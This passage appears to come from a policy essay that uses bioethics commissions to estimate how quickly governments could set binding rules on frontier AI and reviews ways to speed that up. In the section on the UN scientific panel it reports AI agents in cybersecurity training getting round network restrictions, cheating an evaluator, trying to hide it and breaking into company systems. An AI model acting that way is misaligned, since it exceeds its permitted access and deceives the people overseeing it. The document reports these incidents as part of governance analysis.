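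Some questions about AI do not change this quickly, however. The question of how much risk a company may impose on people who have not agreed to it is the same whether a model can work for an hour or a year. Warnock's committee made progress by replacing the question of when life begins with that of how far the law should protect an embryo. A commission on AI might similarly leave the state of the technology to others and decide what level of risk would justify stopping a developer.

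### An inquiry announced in January 2027

Suppose a government announces an inquiry into frontier AI on 1 January 2027, and the inquiry first meets at the start of April. The three-month gap is based on Warnock's committee, which met three months after its announcement, and on the EU, which took three months to appoint its expert group. For the other two stages, we use the fifteen deliberation times in the historical record and the estimated curve for the wait from report to rule.

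If the commission deliberates for fourteen months, it will report in June 2028, with seven months left in the year. Three of the fourteen biomedical reports led to a rule within seven months, so the chance of a rule by the end of 2028 is 21 per cent. If the commission takes as long as Canada's did, it will not report until August 2031, so the chance is zero. Averaging the chances calculated this way for all fifteen deliberation times gives 16 per cent.

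| By the end of | Chance the commission has reported | Chance of a binding rule that follows its advice |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 33% | 3% |
| 2028 | 67% | 16% |
| 2030 | 87% | 30% |
| 2035 | 100% | 49% |
| 2040 | 100% | 58% |

The middle column reaches 100 per cent only because the fifteen cases leave out commissions that never reported. A commission that followed Warnock's timetable would report in January 2029, and its Act would pass in spring 2035.

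| Change to the calculation | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 16% | 30% | 49% |
| Members take a year to appoint, as with NBAC | 6% | 27% | 48% |
| One commission in nine never reports | 14% | 27% | 44% |
| Deliberation as fast as the seven AI reports | 23% | 36% | 51% |
| Each case timed straight through, from first meeting to rule | 21% | 36% | 51% |
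| Without the American cases | 11% | 32% | 65% |

The main estimate assumes that how long a commission takes to report is unrelated to how long it then waits for a rule, but the Canadian and Irish bodies were slow at both stages. Timing each case from start to finish accounts for this and raises the early figures a little, because the long delays fall on the same few cases. If a commission reports as fast as the AI bodies have, the figure for the end of 2028 rises but the one for 2035 barely changes, since by then the wait for a legislature matters far more than the wait for a report.

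The chance by the end of 2028 is no higher than one in four under any of these variations. The sampling error is larger than the differences between most of the rows. With so few cases, the data are consistent with a chance for 2035 of anywhere from about one in four to four in five.

Some differences between embryos and AI raise the estimate, and others lower it. A government that already has a bill and a reason to sign it, as California's did, should expect to do better than these figures. The lack of a marker and the cross-border problem lower the estimate, mainly for limits on what companies may build. The estimate seems about right for duties to disclose and test in a country with no bill ready, but too high for a limit on capability.

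### Set against forecasts of AI

Whether 16 per cent by the end of 2028 is alarming depends on what AI will be able to do by then. Lifland and colleagues all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, according to Digg's November 2026 report, *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. By "Minimal AGI", Legg means roughly a system that can do the mental work a typical person can, which is a lower standard than outperforming top experts.

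The hypothetical inquiry would have a one-in-three chance of reporting by the end of 2027 and a 3 per cent chance of producing a rule by then. If these forecasters are right, a commission appointed now would be giving advice on a situation that already existed.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. That would leave time for a report and a long fight in the legislature, but the chance of a matching rule by the end of 2040 is only 58 per cent.

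These forecasts are less stable than the historical record. In spring 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change in August. The group's forecasts moved sharply in November, mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. Even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up as large as the one the group inferred from that estimate. Outsiders can't see most of the evidence behind the estimate, so the next revision could go in either direction.

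In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI will keep improving quickly and may automate some AI research, but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. Hospitals, courts and firms take years to reorganise around a new tool. On this view, a commission has more time than benchmark results suggest, because the harms it is trying to prevent arrive as people adopt AI.

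The historical comparison is persuasive for most uses of AI, where somebody has to buy a system, trust it and change how they work. It is less persuasive for companies that use AI to build better AI, which have already reorganised around it, and for attackers, who don't need an institution's approval to use a model that finds security flaws.

### What can wait for a commission

The harm done by waiting depends mostly on whether a later rule can repair what happens in the meantime. By that test, a commission is a reasonable way to decide who pays when a hospital's AI system makes a mistake, what an employer must tell applicants it has screened by software, or whether a chatbot may present itself as a friend to a child. People will suffer while they wait, including the loan applicants affected by the EU's postponement. But courts can compensate some of them, and a law passed in 2031 would still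 protect everybody from then on.

It is harder to say whether a slow commission would help settle how much danger a developer may impose on the public. The answer will stay useful however capable models become, so a slow commission could do useful work on it. But a company making that decision for itself in 2027 will not have the answer, and it may act before a legislature provides one.

For a few decisions, an answer in the 2030s would probably come too late:

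- whether a company may hand its AI research over to AI systems;
- whether it may publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of a system that could help to cause mass harm;
- whether anybody may build a system that people might be unable to control.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause. It also covers the many sceptics. Even if a government doubts Christiano's dates and considers a takeover unlikely, a one-in-six chance of a rule by the end of 2028 is poor protection against that risk.

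If a government refers these decisions to a commission and does nothing else, developers may go ahead in the meantime, just as British scientists could lawfully experiment on embryos until the Act took effect. Parliament could accept this because it could still stop later experiments, but a law passed in 2035 could not recall an AI model whose weights had been on the internet since 2028.

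## Ways to get advice faster

An inquiry into frontier AI announced on 1 January 2027 would have about a one-in-three chance of reporting that year. A government that wants an answer sooner can keep a permanent commission, rely on scientific panels that publish on a schedule, put the question to citizens chosen by lot, or use AI to help a group agree on wording. The first three have some track record, but the evidence for the fourth comes mostly from experiments.

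### Keeping a commission in place

President Clinton could ask about cloning the day after the news of Dolly, and have a report 105 days later, because his commission already had members. President Obama was in nearly as good a position in May 2010, when the geneticist Craig Venter's institute announced a bacterium that ran on a genome built in the laboratory. Obama had just appointed a Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, which had not yet met, and he asked it to report within six months. It took about seven. This case is not among the fifteen in the historical record because the members saw no need for a ban or a new statute, so there was no rule to wait for.

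Obama's bioethics commission closed in 2017, and the United States has not had one since. *Recommending a New Presidential Bioethics Commission*, by Wolf, Charo and colleagues, includes a history that suggests why. Congress created the first two national commissions by statute, but Clinton, Bush and Obama each created theirs by executive order. A president can issue an order without a vote in Congress, but the next president can end the practice by not issuing another. Neither Trump, in his first term, nor Biden appointed a successor. Presidents probably also have little to gain from a commission. Clinton had to disown part of his embryo panel's advice within hours, and Bush's critics accused him of ignoring his council.

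In 2022 Wolf, Charo and their colleagues, a working group convened by the leadership of the National Academy of Sciences, urged Biden to appoint a new commission. They were thinking of the pandemic, which had raised questions about how to run vaccine trials quickly and who should get scarce treatments, but they also listed climate change and the use of AI in medicine, where regulators have to decide, for example, how to check an algorithm that keeps changing after approval. They thought the old executive orders could serve as a template. The commission would have a dozen or more members from science, law, philosophy and theology, a professional staff, and freedom to choose some of its own topics. Several of the group, including Capron, had served on earlier commissions, so they knew how the institution worked but were hardly neutral about its value.

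They proposed including some members who knew about AI, but with hospitals and public health in mind, not frontier AI. A standing body saves start-up time only on questions within its remit, and whether a company may hand its research over to AI systems would have been outside this one's main remit.

A standing commission costs little, since its members serve part-time and its staff is modest. Keeping it useful is harder, because it has to find work between crises, and a report that nobody in government asked for usually has no sponsor. A president can fill a commission quickly, but it rarely outlasts that presidency. Congress tried the alternative in the 1980s with its own Biomedical Ethics Board, made up of equal numbers of legislators from each party. The board's expert committee stopped work because the legislators could not agree on how to fill a single vacancy.

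A president who waits for a crisis before signing the order to create a commission gets almost none of the benefit. Clinton's commission held its first meeting a year after he signed its order.

### Scientific assessments on a schedule

Scientists have set up something closer to a standing body for AI, though it only assesses evidence. At the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit in November 2023, governments asked for a shared assessment of what the most capable systems can do and how dangerous they are. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, has chaired the resulting International AI Safety Report from the start. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full one in January 2025, fourteen months after the summit. The biomedical commissions also took a median of fourteen months to deliberate, but Bengio's group did not dissolve after finishing its report.

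The International AI Safety Report soon added shorter "key updates" because a report every year was too slow. Bengio (2025) wrote in the foreword to the October update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, that significant changes could happen within months and sometimes weeks. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) gave examples. Between January and August 2025, the software tasks that the best systems could finish half the time grew from about 40 minutes of human work to more than two hours. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over a hundred fields, rose from about 5 to about 25 per cent. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), on technical safeguards, followed in November, and the International AI Safety Report (2026) announced its second full edition on 3 February 2026.

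| Body | Publication | Date |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Interim report | May 2024 |
| | First full report | January 2025 |
| | Update on capabilities and risks | October 2025 |
| | Update on safeguards | November 2025 |
| | Second full report | February 2026 |
| UN scientific panel | Preliminary report | July 2026 |
| | Brief on AI agents and loss of control | September 2026 |
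| | Brief on AI capacity-building | November 2026 |

The second edition still aged quickly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated that agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. By November, METR's estimate was about a working week, though it used a looser standard of 50 per cent success.

The way the International AI Safety Report is written and reviewed explains its speed. More than thirty people write it. Outside specialists read the early drafts, and a fuller draft then goes to a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, to senior researchers, and to companies and civil society groups. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the companies that reviewed the 2026 edition. The writers take up comments where they think it appropriate, and Bengio, the chair,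 has final responsibility. No reviewer can veto the text, and none has to sign it. The report therefore carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or the governments that supported it. The 2026 edition also dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition covered, partly to leave room for a new body at the United Nations.

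That body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, was slow to start, taking about seventeen months from recommendation to the approval of its members. The UN's advisory body recommended it in September 2024, and the General Assembly created it in August 2025. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the Assembly approved the forty members the following February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. But Minkara gives the members' term as three years, so the appointments don't need to be repeated until February 2029.

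The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, five days before a UN meeting of governments in Geneva. The United Nations (2026) promised that a comprehensive report would follow in 2027.

The first single-topic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI shows how quickly such a body can respond to an event. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got round network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No person directed the individual steps. The panel published its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September, drawing on disclosures by both companies and an investigation by METR. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for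 AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the members concluded that stopping the agents this time did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. In their view, the immediate lesson was about a lapse in basic cybersecurity.

The National Commission first met more than two years after the Tuskegee scandal. The panel published its analysis about two months after the incident ended. It could work that quickly because it already existed, others had done the investigating, and it issued the text as an "advance unedited version" that it expected to revise. The panel would have had little to analyse if the companies had disclosed nothing.

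Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, discusses the drawbacks of this speed in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. The UN's climate panel takes six or seven years to produce an assessment, and the biodiversity panel takes three. In both, governments help to set the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries. Governments do none of this for the AI panel, and its briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Oweke has a stake in the issue, because his bloc wanted governments to have more influence over the panel and richer countries refused. Still, a government that has approved a climate summary cannot easily disown it, whereas the United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, voted against appointing the AI panel's members.

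Oweke also doubts that the panel can stay independent of industry, because four of its forty members work mainly for large American technology companies.

### What agreed facts leave open

Neither body tells governments what to do. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" and records a broad consensus that does not require any member to endorse every point. This is not a usable consensus under the definition used for ethics commissions, because it includes no recommendation for a legislature to enact.

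Both bodies describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, while those that wait for proof may get it too late. More research can reduce the uncertainty, but it cannot determine which mistake is worse. That depends on who would suffer from each, and on how much risk those people should have to bear for benefits that may go to others.

Something like this happened in 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each tested new models and could neither show that the models would help somebody make a biological weapon nor rule it out. All three released the models with extra safeguards, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl. Given the same test results, one regulator could have told the companies to wait and another could have thought the extra safeguards excessive, even if everyone agreed on the facts.

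Choosing what to describe already involves judgement. The UN panel defines AI as machine systems that perceive, learn and act. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that this leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and expects policies based on such a definition to leave those people out too. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) similarly criticises the first International AI Safety Report for dealing mainly with technical ways of reducing risk. Both criticisms are reasonable warnings about emphasis. The evidence can still be useful, and Warnock's committee also started from a particular biologist's account of the embryo.

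A commission on AI could save work by starting from these reports. The National Commission had to order its own survey of fetal research, but a commission on AI could have an equivalent survey on its first day. The reports would help less with choosing rules. The UN panel counted more than forty types of governance instrument for AI, from codes of ethics to legislation, and found limited evidence on whether they work. Someone would also still have to define acceptable harm. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put the lack of a definition ahead of every other gap in British oversight.

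### Citizens chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly gives that kind of question to ordinary people. The organisers invite a large random sample of the population and choose members from those who accept, so that the group matches the country in age, sex, region and so on. The members hear experts and campaigners over several weekends, discuss the question in small groups with trained facilitators, and vote on recommendations.

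Scheinerman's *Resurrecting the Presidential Commission For The Study of Bioethical Issues* proposes that the United States revive its commission and attach a randomly chosen group of lay people to every project. Scheinerman argues that lay people can judge technical risks and know things experts tend not to, such as what it is like to live with an illness or to distrust doctors for good reason. Capron had suggested in 2017 that a commission simply collect more comments online, but Scheinerman worries that comments come from people with spare time and from organised interests. The letters to Warnock's committee, which were heavily against embryo research, support this concern.

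Ireland has the best-known citizens' assembly. Its parliament voted to set one up in July 2016, and 99 citizens first met that October under a Supreme Court judge, Mary Laffoy. They took up abortion in November, spent five weekends on it, and voted the following April. Sixty-four per cent wanted abortion to be available without restriction as to reason. Laffoy's report followed in June 2017, seven months after the first weekend on abortion. A parliamentary committee then considered it, voters removed the constitutional ban in May 2018 by 66 per cent to 34, and a statute allowing abortion on request up to twelve weeks became law that December. The law came eighteen months after the report, compared with nineteen years for Ireland's commission on assisted reproduction.

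The assembly explains only part of the difference. Irish campaigners had pressed for change for years, especially since 2012, when Savita Halappanavar died after a hospital refused to end a pregnancy she was already miscarrying. The law took six years if counted from her death. The assembly members' vote was also very close to the referendum result, which suggests that the assembly reflected a change in public opinion more than it caused one. It probably helped by showing politicians that they could survive a vote on abortion.

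France used a citizens' assembly as well as its permanent ethics committee. In September 2022 the committee accepted that the law might allow assisted dying under strict conditions, and President Macron announced a citizens' convention the same day. Its 184 members met for 27 days between 9 December 2022 and 2 April 2023. About three-quarters of those voting favoured some form of assisted dying, but members disagreed about who should qualify. A government bill lapsed when Macron dissolved the National Assembly in June 2024. The deputies did not pass a new one until May 2025, more than two years after the convention's vote, and it still had to go through the Senate.

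Both countries took about three months to recruit and prepare their citizens, as long as Warnock's committee took from its announcement to its first meeting, so an assembly saves no start-up time. It is also expensive for its size, because organisers must pay for travel, hotels, facilitators and witnesses for a hundred people or more every weekend it meets. Organisers also have considerable influence, because they choose the witnesses and the question.

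Assemblies on AI have so far tended to get broad questions. In early 2024, Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen people over three weekends and asked for their vision of AI in Europe. A group asked such a broad question will produce priorities, much as the EU's expert group produced principles. Members of the Irish and French assemblies could vote because they were asked whether to permit a specific practice.

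The deliberative poll, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, is quicker. A random sample of people answer a questionnaire, read balanced briefing papers, spend a weekend or so talking with each other and with experts, and answer the questionnaire again. The change in their answers shows how their views shift once they have considered the matter. But participants do not have to agree or write anything together, so a minister receives percentages and must still work out a rule.

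### AI as a mediator

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to speed up the writing itself. They described their system in *Science* in October 2024 and called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that legitimate rules come from free and equal discussion. The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of about five.

Each member first wrote a private opinion on a question of public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model used these opinions to draft several statements that the group might share. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system used the predicted rankings to run a simulated election among the drafts. Members then rated the leading drafts and wrote criticisms, which the models used to produce a revised statement.

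Members preferred the AI's statement to one by a human mediator 56 per cent of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points, and the revised statements reflected the minority's criticisms as well as the majority's. The researchers repeated the exercise with about 200 people chosen to resemble the British population and got similar results.

These effects are modest, as a preference of 56 to 44 is close to an even split. The human mediators were fellow participants, not professionals. The members did not have to live with a rule afterwards and faced no organised opponent. An official commission drafts under harder conditions, since any member may publish a dissent.

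Later research gives a reason for caution about the rise in agreement. The UN panel's preliminary report cites experiments in which conversation with AI changed voters' attitudes, by up to 25 percentage points among opposition voters when researchers had optimised the model for persuasion. Related work found that models become less accurate as they become more persuasive. The Habermas Machine's designers did not train it to push a view, but people could still agree more after reading its text either because the compromise is fair or because the wording is skilful, and they might not be able to tell which.

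The objection is stronger when the subject is AI. A company that expects regulation would be supplying the tool that determines which wording the group sees first, and a small tilt in each draft would be very hard to detect. Companies already sponsor other kinds of deliberation. In 2023 Meta paid for a deliberative poll on chatbots, run with Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford, which involved about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Independent academics ran the discussions, but Meta had an obvious interest in the answers. A commission could reduce the problem by using a model that outsiders can inspect, publishing every draft and letting any member demand a draft written by a person. It would be simpler not to use such tools for questions about the companies that make them.

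It is also unclear how much of a commission's time drafting takes. With AI, the National Commission's staff could have turned each transcript into a draft the same evening, but the members would still have met only once a month. Faster drafting therefore helps a commission only if its members meet more often.

### How much time the methods save

| Method | Start-up | Deliberation | What the government receives |
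|---|---|---|---|
| Standing commission with a deadline | Days, if it has members | 3½ to 7 months | Recommendations where members nearly agree |
| Scheduled scientific assessment | None between appointments | 2 to 4 months | Evidence, no recommendation |
| Citizens' assembly | About 3 months | 4 to 7 months | A majority vote on what to permit |
| AI-assisted drafting | Depends on the body using it | Shortens drafting only | Wording, untested in legislation |

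No method has clearly beaten the best commissions. The French convention took 114 days from its first session to its last, nine more than Clinton's commission took to report on cloning. The convention did better on substance because its members voted on whether to permit assisted dying, while the commission agreed that cloning a child was unsafe and left the moral question for later. The National Commission spent five and a half months on fetal research and came close to unanimity, which neither assembly did.

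A standing commission could combine these methods by taking its evidence from the latest scientific assessment and referring one narrow question of principle to an assembly while it worked out the details. Based on the times above, this would take well under a year if the commission already had its members.

We can estimate from the record how faster advice would affect the date of a rule. Suppose a government put a question about frontier AI to an existing commission on 1 January 2027 and got the answer in 105 days, in mid-April. Suppose also that the wait for a rule is again based on the same fourteen cases.

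| Chance of a binding rule by the end of | New commission | Existing commission, 105-day report |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 16% | 29% |
| 2030 | 30% | 36% |
| 2035 | 49% | 51% |

The chance by the end of 2028 nearly doubles, which matters a good deal if the more aggressive forecasts of AI progress are right. By 2035 it barely changes. The calculation assumes governments are as likely to adopt a quick report as a slow one. The American reports were the quickest in the record and had the worst results, though that was probably due more to Congress than to the commissions' speed.

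## Ways to put rules in force faster

Most of the wait for a rule comes after a commission has reported, so faster advice shortens only part of it. Governments and scientists have found several ways to shorten the rest, or to put a temporary rule in place before anybody reports.

### A funding ban in eight days

President Clinton asked his bioethics commission about cloning on 24 February 1997. On 4 March, three months before the commission reported, he banned the use of federal money to clone people. He used a memorandum to the heads of departments, which is simpler to issue than a numbered executive order. Clinton (1997) wrote in *Memorandum on the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings* that the existing restrictions did not explicitly cover embryos created for implantation in a womb and did not apply to every federal agency. He could close both gaps without a vote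 in Congress because a president directs how agencies spend their money.

Clinton's ban on federal funding for human cloning took no money away from researchers, since the government was, as far as he knew, funding no such research (Clinton (1997), in *Remarks Announcing the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings*). The ban was meant to reassure the public while the commission worked. Harold Varmus, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), said it would give the commission "time to think things through", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Bans U.S. Funds for Human Cloning Research*.

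The memorandum could not restrict private funding, so Clinton asked companies, universities and foundations to observe a voluntary moratorium. White House staff had already called people in the biotechnology industry, and he said they seemed glad to take part.

When Clinton sent Congress a bill in June, he promised to keep the funding ban until he signed a statute, but Congress never sent him one (Clinton (1997), in *Remarks Announcing Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition Legislation*). According to the Congressional Research Service (2005), the House later passed a wider bill that also banned cloning embryos for research, but it stalled in the Senate.

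An interim rule can weaken the case for a permanent one. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the Biotechnology Industry Organization, which represented nearly 850 companies, opposed human cloning but also opposed a new law banning it. It argued that Congress did not need to act because the funding ban was already in place and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could enforce existing law against everyone else.

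The FDA claimed that power. Its *Use of Cloning Technology to Clone a Human Being* describes a letter telling researchers that they could not try to create a person by cloning without an approved application of the kind drug companies file before a clinical trial. Unlike the president's ban, this requirement covered private clinics. But Congress wrote the FDA's statutes for drugs and biological products, and some lawyers doubted that they applied to a cloned embryo. Nobody appears to have tested the FDA's claim in court.

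### A pause that scientists called themselves

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that a modified bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other inserted DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. The group also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting.

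About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, attended that meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They replaced the pause with a scale that matched precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. The safest experiments needed only ordinary laboratory practice, riskier ones needed sealed rooms or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and a few remained off limits. The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter, and researchers who broke them could lose their grants.

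Scientists appear to have kept to the pause, for reasons that may not apply elsewhere. The field was small, and most of its American laboratories depended on NIH money. The letter named the experiments to avoid and asked people to wait only until somebody had assessed the risks. The signers were giving up their own experiments, so nobody could accuse them of holding back their rivals.

The guidelines had the same weakness as Clinton's ban, because they bound only laboratories with federal grants and companies followed them by choice. Congress considered bills in 1977 to cover everyone but passed none. The NIH began to relax the guidelines within a few years, as experience suggested that the early fears had been excessive.

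The organisers of the Asilomar meeting limited it to laboratory safety and left out the use of recombinant DNA on people or in weapons. This made agreement easier, much as concentrating on safety helped Clinton's commission to agree on cloning a child. The commission had the precedent in mind, and Raub, its acting executive director, told a congressional hearing in 1997 that the staff had ordered a study of earlier moratoria on recombinant DNA, gene therapy and fetal research.

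### Licensing without a law

Enoch Powell's bill to ban embryo research won its first vote in the House of Commons in February 1985. The following month, the Medical Research Council, which funds British medical research, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up the Voluntary Licensing Authority. They did not wait for Parliament to create the licensing body backed by law that Warnock's committee had recommended.

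The Voluntary Licensing Authority included lay members as well as doctors and scientists. It published guidelines that adopted the fourteen-day limit, visited clinics and laboratories, and approved those that met its standards. In 1989 it renamed itself the Interim Licensing Authority, a hint that ministers were taking too long to legislate. It handed over to the statutory regulator in 1991.

Britain had a working licensing system eight months after the Warnock report, about six years before the statutory one began. The authority that ran it had no legal power, and a clinic that lost its approval could go on treating patients. It relied on the research council's money, the royal college's standing in the profession and researchers' fear of a ban, since any clinic that ignored the authority would have helped the campaign for one.

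The statutory regulator probably started quickly because of this trial run. Clinics already knew what an inspection involved, and the new body inherited tested guidelines. Victoria, which had no comparable trial run, needed nearly four years to bring its Act into force.

Opponents of embryo research had reason to be less impressed, because the profession had licensed itself to do something that most voting MPs had just supported banning. The Authority's good record then became an argument for permitting it. Voluntary licensing shows whether rules work in practice, but it also gives the people under those rules several years to make their activity normal.

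### Nineteen days to a criminal offence

On 15 November 2001 the High Court in London ruled that the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 did not cover cloned embryos, because the Act referred to fertilisation and cloning skips that step. The Pro-Life Alliance had brought the case to expose this gap in the law. Britain had no explicit ban on cloning a child because ministers had relied on the regulator to refuse licences for it, and the ruling meant that nobody needed a licence.

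The government introduced a bill in the House of Lords on 21 November. The Lords took it through every stage on 26 November, and the Commons did the same on 29 November. It became law on 4 December, 19 days after the ruling, and came into force at once, according to the Department of Health's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (2001). The Act made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation.

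Parliament could move this fast because the question was narrow and had an agreed answer. In December 1998 a British panel had advised that cloning a child should never be permitted, but that cloning embryos for research should be allowed (Domestic Policy Council's *British Policy on Human Cloning* (1998), a briefing for the Clinton White House). Ministers had already promised to put the ban into law. The rule still came almost three years after the panel's report, and the emergency shortened only the last stage.

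The government left the contested half of the subject, cloning embryos for research, to the courts. Such cloning was unregulated until the government's appeal was heard (Progress Educational Trust). The appeal took about two months, and on 18 January 2002 the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the ruling (Hansard (2002)). The House of Lords, then the highest court, later agreed. The judges reasoned that Parliament could not have meant to treat embryos differently according to how they were made.

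The judges' decision meant that the 1990 Act had covered cloned embryos all along, so the gap Parliament had rushed to fill had never existed. The emergency Act did little harm, because hardly anyone wanted to defend cloning a child, and Parliament repealed it in 2008 when it wrote a broader rule into the main statute. A rushed law on a disputed subject could do more damage, since MPs and peers have little chance to find a bill's mistakes in one day.

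### Powers that Parliament grants in advance

The 1990 Act listed the purposes for which the regulator could license embryo research, mainly infertility, miscarriage and inherited disease. It also let ministers add purposes by regulation if both Houses approved. The first big test of this power was stem cell research. In August 2000 the chief medical officer's expert group recommended allowing embryo research into serious diseases more generally. The Commons approved the change in December by 366 votes to 174, the Lords followed in January, and the regulations came into force on 31 January 2001, five months after the report.

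Before the vote, the 1998 panel recommended extending the purposes, and ministers then asked the chief medical officer's group to examine the subject again, which took fourteen months. The whole process lasted a little over two years. Some peers were still uneasy, and the Lords appointed a select committee to examine stem cell research after the vote instead of before it.

Regulations can cover only what the Act behind them covers. According to BioCentury's *More muddle on cloning, stem cells* (2001), the November ruling "effectively derailed" the government's plans for regulating the research. Ministers maintained that the regulations still stood (Hansard, 2001), but for two months the regulator had no clear authority over researchers who wanted to obtain stem cells from cloned embryos.

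The second test took longer. In 2008, Parliament amended the Act to let ministers permit a future technique for preventing mitochondrial disease. Researchers in Newcastle showed in April 2010 that such a technique might be feasible. A scientific review followed in 2011, then an ethics report from the Nuffield Council and a public consultation in 2012. The regulator advised ministers in March 2013. Ministers consulted again on draft regulations in 2014 and commissioned further safety reviews. The Commons approved the regulations in February 2015 by 382 votes to 128.

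The process took nearly five years from the Newcastle experiment, even though it needed no new Act. Ministers using delegated powers do not have to wait for a place in Parliament's timetable, but they still have to consult, and in this case they chose to consult a great deal. The regulator licensed the first clinic in 2017. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported that eight children had been born.

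The main objection to delegated powers is that they reduce scrutiny. MPs debated mitochondrial donation for ninety minutes and could accept or reject the regulations but not amend them. Opponents thought a change that children would pass on to their own children deserved a full bill. But Parliament had already debated the power itself in 2008 and limited its use to one kind of disease. That answer to the objection would be much weaker for a statute that let ministers regulate whatever they liked.

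### A code under a statute

The AI Act sets broad duties for the providers of general-purpose models and leaves the detail to a code of practice. The European Commission convened nearly a thousand participants in September 2024 to draft it, with independent experts as chairs. The chairs published a first draft on 14 November 2024 and a final version on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, about twenty months after the first draft.

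The code was quicker than the EU's standards for high-risk AI, partly because its drafters did not need the consent of national standards bodies and partly because it is voluntary. A company can sign the code and follow it, or show in some other way that it meets its duties under the Act. Most of the leading Western developers signed, but Meta refused.

A company that declines to sign still has to obey the Act. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control (Xinhua, 2026, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*). The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, and can restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

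EU officials can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it and order a provider to correct a fault (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai). But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In the Yicai report, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and urged the Commission to use its powers more actively.

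A code also depends on a statute, and the AI Act took more than three years to pass. Once the statute exists, though, the code can change without new legislation. This suits AI, where the right safety test may be different next year, provided that the drafters do not have to decide how much risk is acceptable. The EU's code largely leaves that decision to the companies, which set their own thresholds and justify them to the Commission.

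### Limits that a measurement triggers

All of these mechanisms start when a government or a profession decides to act. Developers could instead be required to stop when they reach a level of capability agreed in advance. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

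Their yardstick came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Before a model learns to solve problems or follow instructions, developers train it to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The text comes in short pieces called tokens. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, then:

loss = average of −ln(*p*) over all the tokens

perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>

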